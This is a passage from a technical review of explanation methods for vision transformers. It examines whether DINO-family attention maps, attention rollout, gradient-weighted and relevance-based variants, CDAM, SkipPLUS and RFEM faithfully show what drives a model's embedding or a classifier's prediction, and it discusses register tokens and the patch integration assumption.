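| DINOv2, selected heads from all layers | 25.7 | 30.7 | 19.7 |
| DINOv3, TokenCut | 26.0 | 30.3 | 19.8 |
| DINOv3, selected heads from the last layer | 27.5 | 31.4 | 20.5 |
| DINOv3, selected heads from all layers | 30.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

With DINOv3, most of the gain came from adding heads from earlier layers. Dropping the unsuitable heads from the last layer improved the result by only about one point. Even the best version found a good box in little more than a third of the images.

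These gains don't measure the advantage over class-token maps, because TokenCut already works with patches. Rawlekar and colleagues base their case against class-token maps on example images and on TokenCut's earlier improvement over methods that use the class token. The experiment does show that keys from the last layer lack some of the information about where objects are.

Patch similarities are also further from an explanation than the class token's attention. The network compares queries with keys and never uses the dot product of two keys or two values. The similarity maps also need more processing, and Rawlekar and colleagues invert them to make dark objects appear bright. The objects are probably dark because the patches of a small object resemble few others, while a patch of grass resembles many other patches of grass. A bright patch in an inverted map stands out from the rest of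 the image, but it may have little effect on the embedding.

### Using attention to choose what a classifier sees

*A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* uses DINO's attention maps to choose which regions of an image to use for classification. The method imitates how people look at a scene, with short fixations separated by quick eye movements called saccades. The paper also compares DINO's maps with those of UNISAL, a model trained on recordings of where people fixate.

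DINO's maps guided the fixations better overall than UNISAL's. UNISAL's maps are smooth and usually have a single peak, so they keep the fixations in a few small areas, whereas DINO's heads can highlight several separate regions. But DINO's maps also exposed more of the image, which would help a classifier even if the regions were no better chosen. A fairer comparison would expose the same area with both methods. UNISAL only predicts gaze, so this result doesn't measure how closely DINO's heads match people's actual gaze.

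The paper concludes that DINO's attention reflects where the discriminative information in an image is. The test provides stronger evidence than an outline because it measures how useful the chosen regions are for classification. But regions can be sufficient for classification even if the model did not rely on them when it had the whole image. For example, a boat's hull may be enough to recognise a boat, even if a probe on the complete photograph relies mainly on the water.

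### From outline to explanation

People who use an attention map as an explanation usually infer that when the map outlines a dog, the class token takes most of its information from the dog. They then conclude that the embedding, and any classifier that uses it, depends mainly on the dog.

Caron, Walmer and their colleagues test whether the attention map outlines the object in an image. They don't test whether the embedding depends on the regions with high attention weights, because they never change the object and measure the effect on the embedding. The results for MAE and the network trained with labels are a reason for caution about inferring this dependence, since MAE had good outlines but a poor embedding, while the network trained with labels had poor outlines but a good embedding.

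The class token's attention map can outline a dog perfectly and still fail to explain the prediction of a probe trained on the embedding. The last layer's attention weights leave out the mixing between tokens in the eleven earlier layers, which is why other methods combine the attention of all layers. A patch with a high weight may also have a value vector that hardly changes the class token. Finally, the probe may make little use of what the embedding contains about the dog.

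A deletion test would check the step directly. It would blur the patches with high attention and, in a separate run, an equal number with low attention, then compare how much the embedding or a probe's logit changes.

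## Attention rollout and class-specific attention maps

A raw attention map covers only one layer, so it doesn't show how earlier layers mixed the tokens. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all layers to trace the class token's attention back to the original patches, but the resulting map is the same for every class. Later methods make the map class-specific, mostly by adding gradients, and some of them rely mainly on the gradients and only secondarily on attention.

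### How rollout combines the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced rollout for language models. Let A_L be the attention matrix of layer L, averaged over the heads. Each row belongs to one token and lists the weights that its query gives to all tokens, so the row sums to one. Rollout starts with the identity matrix, R₀ = I, and updates it at each layer:

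R_L = ½(A_L + I)R_(L−1)

The heat map is the class token's row of the final matrix, without the entry for the class token itself.

The identity matrix represents the skip connection, which adds each token's old value to the output of the attention step. If attention copied tokens, a layer would turn the tokens X into X + AX, or (A + I)X. The factor ½ makes the rows sum to one again. Multiplying the matrices has the same effect as following every path from a patch to the class token, multiplying the weights along each path, and adding the results.

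Take a class token and two patches in a network with two layers. In layer 1, patch 1 attends only to patch 2, while the class token and patch 2 attend to themselves. The rows of ½(A₁ + I) are then (1, 0, 0) for the class token, (0, ½, ½) for patch 1 and (0, 0, 1) for patch 2. In layer 2, the class token attends only to patch 1, so its row of ½(A₂ + I) is (½, ½, 0). Rollout gives

½·(1, 0, 0) + ½·(0, ½, ½) = (½, ¼, ¼)

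The raw map of layer 2 puts all the weight on patch 1. Rollout assigns a weight of ½ to the class token and ¼ to each patch, because half of what patch 1's token holds after layer 1 came from patch 2. Once the software drops the class token and rescales the map, both patches are equally bright.

### What rollout assumes

Rollout would be exact if a network had one head per layer, its attention steps copied tokens unchanged, and it had no other operations. Real transformers differ from this in several ways.

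Abnar and Zuidema average the heads for simplicity, which gives every head the same influence. If one head attends to a dog and strongly changes the class token, while another attends to a wall and barely changes it, the dog and the wall still get equal weight.

The factor ½ is based on the assumption that the skip connection and the attention step contribute equally for every token in every layer. Over 12 layers, the path that uses only skip connections gets a weight of (½)¹², or about 0.02%. If the skip connection contributed 90% in each layer, that path's weight would be about 28%.

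Rollout also ignores the value vectors, which contain what each token passes on. Suppose the value matrix in layer 1 of the example shrinks everything to a tenth. Patch 2 then reaches the class token with a tenth of patch 1's strength, but rollout still gives both patches ¼. If the value matrix reverses the sign instead, patch 2's content is subtracted from patch 1's, and the two may cancel. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) object that rollout doesn't distinguish positive from negative contributions, so tokens whose effects cancel can still get high scores.

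Finally, rollout leaves out the feed-forward layers. These process each token separately, so they don't move information between patches, but they can amplify or erase a patch's information before the next attention step.

Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge that they make many simplifying assumptions. They tested rollout on a small language model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, so using that layer alone gave most of the improvement. On a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, they compared the maps with input gradients, and the correlations were only 0.09 for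 raw attention in the last layer and 0.13 for rollout.

They also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each input token to the class token. A path's capacity is its smallest weight, rather than the product of all its weights. Attention flow did about as well as rollout in the verb test, with a correlation of 0.70. However, the computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which is a serious problem for a DINO model with 785 tokens.

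*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout stays closer to the network's forward computation than gradient-based maps do, because attention matrices are part of that computation. This is true of where information can travel, but the matrices don't contain the information itself. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) more modestly treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads influence, not of how the tokens change.

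### Why neither map can explain a class

When a linear probe computes a class logit from a frozen backbone's embedding, only the probe's weights and bias depend on the class. The raw attention map and rollout use only the backbone's attention matrices, so neither map changes when a different class is chosen or the probe is retrained.

Suppose patch 1 of the example shows a dog and patch 2 shows a ball. Suppose also that the probe's "dog" logit depends only on the dog and its "ball" logit only on the ball. Faithful maps would highlight patch 1 for "dog" and patch 2 for "ball". But the raw map highlights patch 1 for both classes, and rollout highlights both patches for both.

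For a self-supervised model, rollout makes more sense as a rough explanation of the embedding. It estimates how much of each patch reaches the class token if the assumptions above hold. It can't show which part of that information a classifier uses.

### Gradient-weighted rollout

Abnar and Zuidema suggested adjusting attention weights with gradients as future work. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, describe one such method, called SAW, which multiplies each layer's attention weights by the gradient of the class score with respect to those weights before applying rollout. In a typical version, each layer's matrix becomes

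Ā_L = I + mean over heads of (G_L ⊙ A_L)

where G_L contains the gradients and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The rest works as in rollout, with Ā_L in place of ½(A_L + I).

The gradient supplies much of what plain rollout lacks. Let o = Σ a_i v_i again be a head's output for the class token in the last layer, and p the gradient of the logit with respect to o. The gradient with respect to the weight a_i is then p·v_i, so the product is

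a_i(p·v_i)

To a first approximation, token i contributes its attention weight times p·v_i to the class logit through an attention head. Here v_i is the token's value vector, and p is a vector that accounts for the feed-forward layer and the probe. Suppose the class token gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two patches, one showing a dog and the other a ball. If p·v is 2 for the dog patch and −1 for the ball patch when the class is "dog", the products are 1 and −0.5. For "ball" the signs may reverse, so the map can change with the class.

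*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) presents a widely used version that also covers transformers that process images and text together. Brocki and colleagues describe the method as accumulating the products of attention and gradient over the layers. It sets negative products to zero before averaging over the heads, so its maps can't show evidence against a class.

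A less obvious problem is that multiplying the layers counts the effect of later layers twice. The gradient for a weight in layer 1 already accounts for everything that happens to the information afterwards, including attention in layer 2, and rollout then multiplies by layer 2 again.

Suppose each patch token in the example starts with the value 1, the class token starts with 0, and attention copies these values. After layer 1, patch 1's token holds 2, which layer 2 adds to the class token. If the probe multiplies the result by w, the logit is 2w and each patch contributes w. The product of attention and gradient is 2w for the class token's attention to patch 1 in layer 2, and w for patch 1's attention to patch 2 in layer 1. Gradient-weighted rollout therefore gives patch 1 a score of 2w and patch 2 a score of 2w·w. With w = 1, the scores are equal, as they should be. With w = 0.5, they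 are 1 and 0.5, although the patches still contribute equally.

Rescaling a probe's weights and biases together can change the relative brightness of two patches, even though it never changes the class with the highest logit. When the gradients are very small, the products of several layers are tiny compared with the identity matrix. The map is then close to a sum of each layer's direct attention from the class token, and it shows little of the mixing between patches that rollout was meant to capture.

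Gradient-weighted rollout is a gradient method that uses attention. A patch needs some attention to get a score, but the gradient determines whether that attention counts for the class, against it or not at all.

### Relevance propagation

The earlier method of Chefer and colleagues, from 2020, replaces the attention weight with a relevance score. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and has four steps:

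1. Give the chosen class a relevance of 1 and all other classes 0.
2. Pass this relevance back through every layer, and record how much reaches each attention weight. Call these amounts P. Also compute the gradients G of the class score with respect to the attention weights.
3. In each layer, multiply P by G entry by entry, set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix.
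4. Multiply the resulting matrices as in rollout and read off the class token's row.

Step 2 is difficult because ordinary LRP handles some transformer operations badly. At a skip connection, two large numbers of opposite sign may nearly cancel. If the old token has the value 100 and the attention step adds −99, the sum is 1, and LRP splits a relevance of 1 into 100 and −99. These shares still add up to 1, but they can grow very large over many layers. LRP also has trouble when an attention step multiplies attention weights by values. For the product 2·3, LRP gives each factor the full relevance, so the total doubles.

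Chefer and colleagues rescale the two shares in proportion to their absolute size. At the skip connection, 100 and −99 become about 0.503 and 0.497. In the product, each factor gets half. This solves the numerical problem, because totals stay constant and the numbers stay small. But the term of −99 receives positive relevance even though it lowered the sum, so the rescaling loses some information about what counted against the result.

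*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* presents the method as class-specific by design, because both the relevance and the gradient start from the chosen class. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* considers the method important because it propagates relevance instead of only displaying attention, and notes that a token can receive a lot of attention without mattering to the class. The method still discards negative products, and its last step still counts later layers twice and reacts to the scale of the probe's weights. The map shows scores determined by relevance and gradients, no longer attention, and only the final multiplication comes from rollout.

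AttnLRP drops the rollout step. According to Ayyar and colleagues, it adds rules for matrix multiplication and other transformer operations that earlier versions of LRP did not cover. Nishankar and colleagues include the attention softmax among these operations. With these rules, AttnLRP can propagate relevance from the logit to the image patches in one pass through the whole network. Attention weights affect how relevance splits along the way, but AttnLRP never displays or combines attention maps, so it is a relevance method rather than an attention-map method.

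### CDAM on DINO

Brocki and colleagues developed class-discriminative attention maps (CDAM) mainly on DINO's small transformer with 8-by-8-pixel patches. They froze the backbone and trained a linear probe for ten epochs, which reached 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet. CDAM looks only at the last block. It takes each token u_i after the block's input normalisation and multiplies it by its own gradient:

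S_i = u_i·(∂y_c/∂u_i)

Unlike Grad-CAM, CDAM doesn't average the gradients over the patches first, so it keeps information about how much attention each patch receives. In the earlier example where Grad-CAM gave (2,1), CDAM gives (0.4, 1.8) if the attention weights stay fixed.

When they don't stay fixed, a token also affects the logit through its key. For a single head, and ignoring bias terms, the full score is

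S_i = a_i [p·v_i + s_i(p·v_i − p·o)]

where s_i is the scaled product of the class token's query and the key of patch i, before the softmax. The term p·v_i is the contribution through the value. The rest is the effect of drawing more attention to the token and away from others.

This second effect can reverse the sign. If p·v_i is 1, p·o is 2 and s_i is 3, the bracket equals 1 + 3·(1 − 2) = −2. The patch contains some evidence for the class, but making its token stronger would take attention from patches with better evidence. A viewer might see the negative score and wrongly conclude that the patch shows something unlike the class.

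Brocki and colleagues noticed that patches with almost no attention always had scores near zero. They inferred that the effect of the keys must vanish, but said they had no theoretical argument for this and would expect the opposite. A simpler explanation, suggested by the formula above, is that both effects are multiplied by a_i, so a patch with no attention scores zero even if the keys matter a great deal for other patches.

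CDAM also works without a probe, using similarity to a concept vector instead of the logit. Brocki and colleagues built the vector for "hammer" from 30 photographs. In a picture of several tools, the map highlighted the hammer but also the wooden handles of screwdrivers. Part of an elephant's wrinkled trunk got positive scores when the concept was "zebra". These results are useful hints about which features are similar in the embedding, but nobody tested whether the wrinkles raised the similarity because they looked like stripes.

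Researchers fine-tuned a DINO model on lung scans to predict eight properties of nodules, such as margin sharpness and diameter. The attention maps mostly highlighted the nodule, while CDAM showed which parts of it counted for or against each prediction. For margin sharpness, CDAM gave the edge positive scores and the body negative scores, but for diameter it gave the body positive scores. Because the model was fine-tuned, these maps don't describe DINO's original features.

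### How CDAM performed

Brocki and colleagues ran their two-way pixel-deletion test on 1,000 random ImageNet images and another 1,000 that contained objects of several classes. The test scores a map by the area between the two curves. Two variants of CDAM each average 50 maps. Smooth CDAM adds noise to the tokens, and Integrated CDAM gradually scales them up from zero.

Another test measured class discrimination. In a picture of a tench and a golden retriever, for example, it ranked the pixels by the retriever map but recorded the logit for "tench". The class-discrimination score is the result with the right map minus the result with the wrong one. Higher values are better in all columns.

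| Method | Random images | Images with several classes | Class discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention map | 771 | 393 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 733 | 643 | 681 |
| Chefer's 2021 method | 957 | 643 | 293 |
| CDAM | 623 | 632 | 739 |
| Integrated CDAM | 753 | 669 | 708 |
| Smooth CDAM | 890 | 827 | 823 |

On random images, the raw attention map did better than plain CDAM, even though raw attention does not depend on the class. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a map that highlights it will often highlight the evidence for the right class too. On images with several classes, CDAM had a clear advantage. Chefer's 2021 method did best on random images, but much of its map stayed the same when the class changed.

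The paper reports that CDAM and its variants clearly outperform the other methods in class discrimination, with Integrated Gradients next at 540. This ranking omits Grad-CAM, which scored 681, only 27 points below Integrated CDAM. CDAM had a larger advantage in a test that blurred random squares of the image and checked whether the scores inside them predicted the change in the logit. On images with several classes, CDAM scored 12.2, Chefer's 2021 method 10.0, Grad-CAM 8.6 and the raw attention map 4.8.

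The class-discrimination test favours maps with negative scores. With the map for the wrong class, CDAM's result was 632 − 739 = −107, so blurring the pixels that mattered most for that class did less damage than blurring those that mattered least. A map that sets all counter-evidence to zero can't produce a negative result as easily. This is a fair reason to prefer signed maps for explaining a classifier, but part of the gap between CDAM and unsigned maps comes from discarding negative values rather than from finding the wrong regions.

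The paper also presents compactness as an advantage of CDAM, because 88% of CDAM scores were at most 5% of the maximum, compared with 56% of scores in the attention map. Even strongly negative scores count as small under this definition.

CDAM leaves out everything before the last block, and Brocki and colleagues say it is only meant to explain that block and the classifier. In the two-layer example, CDAM gives all the credit to patch 1, as the raw attention map does, although half of the information came from patch 2. Despite its name, CDAM is a gradient method. Its formula has no attention term, and attention affects the result only because the gradient passes through the attention step.

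### SkipPLUS

*SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) argues that many explanation methods for transformers fail because they combine the layers badly. Plain rollout keeps the total weight at one, but methods that put other scores into the rollout formula can lose almost all of the weight as small numbers are multiplied across layers. One of these methods, ALTI, sets negative scores to zero in each layer. With rollout, it produced nearly empty maps on a base-size transformer and did worse than a random ranking of patches.

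Their alternative adds maps instead of multiplying matrices. Let M_l be the map that a method produces when it treats the tokens entering layer l as the input. A technique called PLUS adds up the maps for all starting layers, and SkipPLUS uses only the second half of the network. For 12 layers, that is

M = M₇ + M₈ + … + M₁₂

The best combination used DecompX, a method that splits each token into the contributions of each input token and carries these through the network to the class score. Starting DecompX at the first layer gave noisy maps, and starting it at a later layer improved them.

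Mehri and colleagues tested three classifiers, which were a base-size transformer trained on ImageNet, another trained on bone X-rays, and EVA Large. None was a frozen DINO or MoCo v3 backbone. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and 2,000 X-rays, and removed patches completely instead of blurring them. DecompX with SkipPLUS beat rollout, Grad-CAM, Chefer's 2021 method and the other methods on nearly all measures of deletion, insertion and overlap with outlined objects. The exception was insertion on EVA Large, where a combination of attention, gradients and PLUS did slightly better. The deletion results are more informative than the insertion results, because the models worked well even with many patches missing, so random rankings also did well on insertion.

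In the two-layer example with w = 1, DecompX assigns 1 to each patch when it starts at layer 1. When it starts at layer 2, it assigns 2 to patch 1's token and 0 to patch 2's. PLUS adds these maps to get (3, 1), which sums to 4, twice the logit. SkipPLUS keeps only (2, 0), so it doesn't account for the half of the information in patch 1's token that came from patch 2. Its scores can rank patches well, but they aren't shares of the logit.

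Summing raw attention weights over the later layers gives an attention map, but that map does not depend on the class. DecompX decomposes the class score without using gradients. Its scores include the effects of values and later operations as well as attention, so the result is not an attention map.

### Statistical filtering

Ayyar and colleagues try to improve rollout by removing weak attention. Their method, RFEM, does not average the heads at the start. It multiplies the matrices of head 1 across all layers, then those of head 2, and so on. For each head, it keeps only the entries that satisfy

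entry ≥ μ + Kσ

where μ is the mean of the head's combined matrix, σ is its standard deviation and K sets the strictness. With a mean of 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.02 and K = 1, an entry of 0.04 becomes 1 and an entry of 0.02 becomes 0. RFEM then adds up the filtered matrices, giving each head a weight equal to its largest entry before filtering, and displays the class token's row. RFEM-Class also multiplies attention by the gradient of the class score before combining the layers, as SAW does.

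Following head 3 from layer to layer has no clear meaning, because the numbering of the heads is arbitrary. Swapping heads 3 and 7 in one layer, together with the matching parts of the matrix that combines them, would leave every output of the network the same but could change the RFEM map. Abnar and Zuidema had already warned that treating heads separately assumes they don't exchange information. To analyse one head, they treat each layer below it as a single head by summing the attention of all its heads.

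On 5,000 ImageNet images, Ayyar and colleagues measured the difference between deleting the least and the most important pixels first. RFEM scored 8.05 and RFEM-Class 8.33, so adding the class made little difference. AttnLRP scored 8.69, while rollout, SAW, Grad-CAM and Chefer's 2020 method scored at most 7.90. A bright spot in the centre of the image scored 1.26. The tests used a base-size transformer trained with labels, so they don't show how the filter works on DINO or MoCo v3.

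It made more difference on MexCulture, a collection of photographs of Mexican buildings, where the score rose from 0.64 to 0.92. The filter had a smaller effect there. In a standard deletion test, where lower scores are better, rollout scored 0.345, RFEM 0.323 and RFEM-Class 0.282. On these photographs, values of the threshold K between 0.5 and 1 generally worked best, and stricter filtering discarded useful information.

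Ayyar and colleagues also compared the maps with recordings of where people looked in 284 of the photographs. The correlation was 0.41 for rollout, 0.45 for RFEM and 0.49 for RFEM-Class. They argue that agreement with human perception should take precedence over other criteria because people use the maps. But a map copied from the gaze recordings would get a perfect score without containing any information about the network.

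RFEM is still an attention map, since it only filters and combines attention weights. It takes only about a millisecond longer than rollout per image but, like rollout, gives the same map for every class. RFEM-Class is another gradient method that uses attention, and its final filter hides how much the retained patches differ within each head.

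## Whether attention weights show where the output comes from

Suppose DINO's attention map outlines a dog. A user who concludes that a classifier on DINO's embedding relies on the dog makes four assumptions:

1. A patch with a larger attention weight contributes more to what the class token collects.
2. Each patch token in the last layer still describes its own patch.
3. The embedding consists mainly of what the class token collects from the patch tokens in the last layer. This is the patch integration assumption.
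4. Whatever shapes the embedding also determines the classifier's prediction.

DINOv2's small and base models pass the main test of the patch integration assumption, but its largest models fail it. The other three assumptions need their own evidence for models of every size.

### What one attention step adds up

Some transformers have register tokens, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any image patch. Suppose the class token's attention weights are 0.80 on a register, 0.15 on patch A and 0.05 on patch B. The usual software leaves out the register and rescales the patch weights to sum to 1, so the map shows 75% of the attention on A (0.15/0.20) and 25% on B, although the two patches together received only 20% of the original weight.

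The picture also ignores the value vectors. The head's output is

o = 0.80·v_R + 0.15·v_A + 0.05·v_B

If v_A has length 1 and v_B has length 6, the last two terms have lengths 0.15 and 0.30. By this measure B contributes twice as much as A, although A looks three times as bright. Similarly, if v_R had length 0.05, the register's term would have length 0.04, less than either patch's, despite its larger weight.

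Another way to measure a contribution is to remove the token and let the softmax share out its weight among the others. The output then changes by

a_i/(1 − a_i) · (o − v_i)

so the effect depends on how far the token's value is from the average. Let the values be single numbers, 1 for the register, 1 for A and 6 for B. The output is 1.25. Removing A raises it to 1.29, while removing B lowers it to 1.00, a change almost six times as large. A patch whose value equals the average has no effect at all, however much attention it gets, because the other tokens supply the same content.

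### The dispute over attention in language models

Researchers working on language models had already debated whether larger attention weights mean larger contributions to the output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers and question-answering systems, mostly recurrent networks with one attention layer on top. They compared each word's attention weight with its gradient and with the change in output when they left the word out. On film reviews, attention weights had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the effect of leaving words out, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On a collection of newsgroup posts, none of these correlations averaged above 0.14.

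Jain and Wallace kept the network fixed and searched for different attention weights that would give the same output. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but another set that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map of either set is misleading.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. The attention weights come from a component that the network learned together with its other layers, but Jain and Wallace replaced them separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also think that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

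Their objection is even stronger for a vision transformer. In DINO's small model, a head's output has 64 entries, and 16-pixel patches give 197 tokens. Keeping the output fixed and making the weights sum to one imposes 65 equations on 197 weights, which leaves at least 132 independent ways to change the weights slightly without changing the output. Alternative weights therefore exist for every image, whatever the head has learned, and finding some would reveal little about DINO.

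Wiegreffe and Pinter set a harder test by training whole networks to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked on several datasets. On film reviews, one network classified as well as the original, with clearly different attention weights. They also gave attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently. The original weights evidently contain information about which words are useful for the task, but this doesn't establish that the original network relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution to anyone looking for a single faithful interpretation.

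Attention can be almost identical when the results are opposite. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why a language model sometimes uses a word it has been told to avoid, reports that the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded.

Jain and Wallace's most useful result for vision may be their comparison of a recurrent network with a simpler one that processed each word separately before the attention step. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37 for the recurrent network and 0.65 for the simpler one. They suspect the recurrent network's correlation was lower because its vector for each word could contain information from all the others. A vision transformer also mixes information between its tokens, and does so in every layer.

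### Patch tokens that no longer describe their patch

DINOv2's attention maps often contain isolated bright spots in plain areas such as sky, which the original DINO's maps don't. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced these artifacts to patch tokens with unusually long vectors. In the 40-layer giant model, about 2.4% of the tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens first stood out around layer 15 and appeared only after a third of the training. Of six model sizes, only the three largest had them. They mostly occurred where a patch looked like its neighbours, so the network could discard the patch's content while losing little information.

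To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens. One probe predicted the token's position in the image. Others classified the whole image, either into the 1,000 ImageNet classes or by type of aircraft.

| Token | Position | ImageNet class | Aircraft type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch token | 41.7% | 65.8% | 17.1% |
| High-norm patch token | 22.8% | 69.0% | 79.1% |
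| Class token | not tested | 86.0% | 87.3% |

A high-norm token contains less information about its own position but much more about the type of aircraft. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image. If the class token gives such a patch a high weight, the bright spot may correctly show which token the class token draws on. But that token may be at a patch of sky and contain information about the aircraft, so a viewer would be wrong to conclude that the model relies on the sky.

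Ordinary patch tokens don't describe only their own patch either. In the table, ImageNet photographs can be classified with 65.8% accuracy from a single ordinary token, although its patch covers a tiny part of the image. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports 55.6% for ordinary tokens from DINOv2's small model, which has no artifacts. If an attention map highlights a patch on a dog's ear, that patch's token may therefore supply information about the rest of the dog or about the grass. Attention rollout is meant to trace this mixing.

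Darcet and colleagues addressed this by adding register tokens, where the network can store information about the whole image without overwriting a patch. The registers start from learned values, take part in attention like any other token, and are discarded at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, but they chose four, which increased computation by less than 2%.

The high-norm vectors and the information they held moved from the patches into the registers. On the aircraft images, a probe on a register reached 71.1%, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in the same kind of model without registers. Registers also helped LOST, a method that finds objects using similarities between patch tokens. It found a good box in 55.4% of VOC 2007 images with registers and 35.3% without, compared with 61.9% with the original DINO.

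Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed most of these findings, but they found that a patch in DINOv2's large model could dominate the attention map without having an unusually long vector. Darcet and colleagues had treated these two properties as one. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found long vectors in small and base-size models trained with labels or captions, so model size alone doesn't determine whether long vectors appear.

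A patch may also receive high attention but add little to the output. In OpenCLIP, a model trained with captions, Darcet and colleagues saw the artifacts in maps made from the queries and keys, but not in maps made from the values. They suggest that the value matrix filters out whatever makes these tokens unusual. If so, the class token could attend strongly to an artifact without receiving much of its unusual content. They based their suggestion on visual inspection and left a proper investigation for later.

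### Registers and the patch integration assumption

Registers make attention maps cleaner, but the class token can still read from the registers. Lappe and Giese asked how much of the class token's output comes from the patches. They tested four DINOv2 models with registers: small (21 million parameters), base (86 million), large (300 million) and giant (1.1 billion).

They first added up the class token's last-layer attention to patches and to registers, averaged over the heads, on images from COCO. The small and base models attended mostly to patches, while the large and giant models attended more to registers. In the giant model, the class token attended mainly to patches for some images and gave them almost no attention for others. A user can check how much attention goes to patches in any image by adding up the patch weights before rescaling the map.

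Because a large weight can go with a small contribution, Lappe and Giese also intervened in the last attention step. They set all weights on registers to zero to get a patch-only output, then set all weights on patches to zero to get a register-only output. They compared each with the full output using linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √( tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) · tr(YYᵀYYᵀ) )

X and Y each have one row per image, with the average over all images subtracted. XXᵀ contains the similarity between each pair of images, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. CKA is 1 if both outputs arrange the images the same way, apart from overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

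In a hypothetical example, a model processes four photographs: a dog by day, a dog at night, a boat by day and a boat at night. The patches supply the first entry of the output, which is 1 for dogs and −1 for boats. The registers supply the second, which is 3 for day and −3 for night. The patch-only output then has a CKA of 0.11 with the full output, while the register-only output has a CKA of 0.99, because the larger differences between the images come from the registers.

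In DINOv2's small and base models, the patch-only output matched the full output almost perfectly, and Lappe and Giese found no disconnect between patch features and the embedding. The patch integration assumption therefore holds well in these models as far as registers are concerned. Anyone using an attention map from the base model, which is widely used, still has to allow for mixed tokens and differences between value vectors, but not for registers that dominate the output.

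The match did not hold in the large and giant models. In the giant model, the register-only output was closer to the full output than the patch-only output was. The pattern was the same on ImageNet.

A classifier can still use the patches when their CKA is low. In the four-photograph example, the patch entry separates dogs from boats perfectly even though its CKA is only 0.11. Lappe and Giese therefore also trained a classifier on the full output, using one image per class for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and tested it on the partial outputs. It performed poorly on patch-only outputs from the two larger models. Some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input, since the patch-only output also lacks anything the registers add equally to every image. Still, the result makes it unlikely that most of the class information in these models comes through the last-layer patch weights.

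Lappe and Giese show that, for one image, the giant model's attention map looks much cleaner with registers than without them. Yet the cosine similarity between the patch contribution and the full output of the attention step was −0.0092, so the two were practically at right angles. The registers may add a vector so long that the patch contribution hardly matters, or they may partly cancel it. For example, if the patches contribute (1,0) and the registers (−1,5), the sum is (0,5), which is at right angles to the patch contribution.

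The CKA results are stronger evidence than the cosine. If the registers added the same long vector for every image, the cosine could be near zero even if all differences between images came from the patches. CKA avoids this problem because it subtracts the average first. Lappe and Giese also note that not every image shows such an extreme disconnect.

The registers may add different information for each image, even though the register with the longest vector in the giant model had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images. A few huge entries largely determine this similarity. For example, the vectors (100,2) and (100,−2) have a cosine similarity of 0.9992, although their second entries are opposite. The normalisation before the attention step shrinks the huge entries, and the key and value matrices can filter them out, so the smaller, image-specific entries can still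 affect the class token.

### The skip connection

A model without registers can also bypass the patches in its last layer through the class token's skip connection. Lappe and Giese compared the length of the skip contribution with that of the patch contribution in the original DINOv2 models. Both were substantial in the small, base and large models, but the skip contribution dominated in the giant model.

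The class token's changes across layers fit this result. It changed sharply in the last layer of the three smaller models, but in the giant model it was already close to its final value one layer earlier, so the last attention step made only small corrections. In a CKA comparison, patch-only outputs again represented the full output poorly in the larger models. These outputs included even the high-norm patches, since the models had no registers to replace them.

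The giant model still uses the image, because the class token and the registers got their image-specific information from the patches in earlier layers.

Lappe and Giese suggest that very large models have enough capacity to summarize the image early and then store the summary in a few tokens. They recommend building future models without registers or the class token's skip connection, and finding another way to keep the network from recycling patches. How much this would reduce accuracy is still an open question.

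The tests covered only DINOv2. The MoCo v3 and DINO transformers in most heat-map comparisons are small or base-size and have no registers, so DINOv2's smaller models are the closest guide, though an imperfect one because training also affects whether long vectors appear. A user can repeat the intervention on a particular MoCo v3 or DINOv3 model by setting the attention weights on registers to zero in the last layer, or by removing the skip contribution, and measuring how much the embeddings change.

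### Attention maps across training methods

In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) compared the attention maps of four large, publicly available transformers. They averaged the attention heads in the last layer, counted every patch with above-average attention as foreground, and compared this foreground with outlined objects.

| Model | Overlap on ImageNet | Pixel accuracy on ImageNet | Overlap on VOC |
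|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III (trained with labels) | 38.2 | 59.7 | 38.0 |
| CLIP (trained with captions) | 47.1 | 72.1 | 45.4 |
| DINOv2 | 52.4 | 76.1 | 52.8 |
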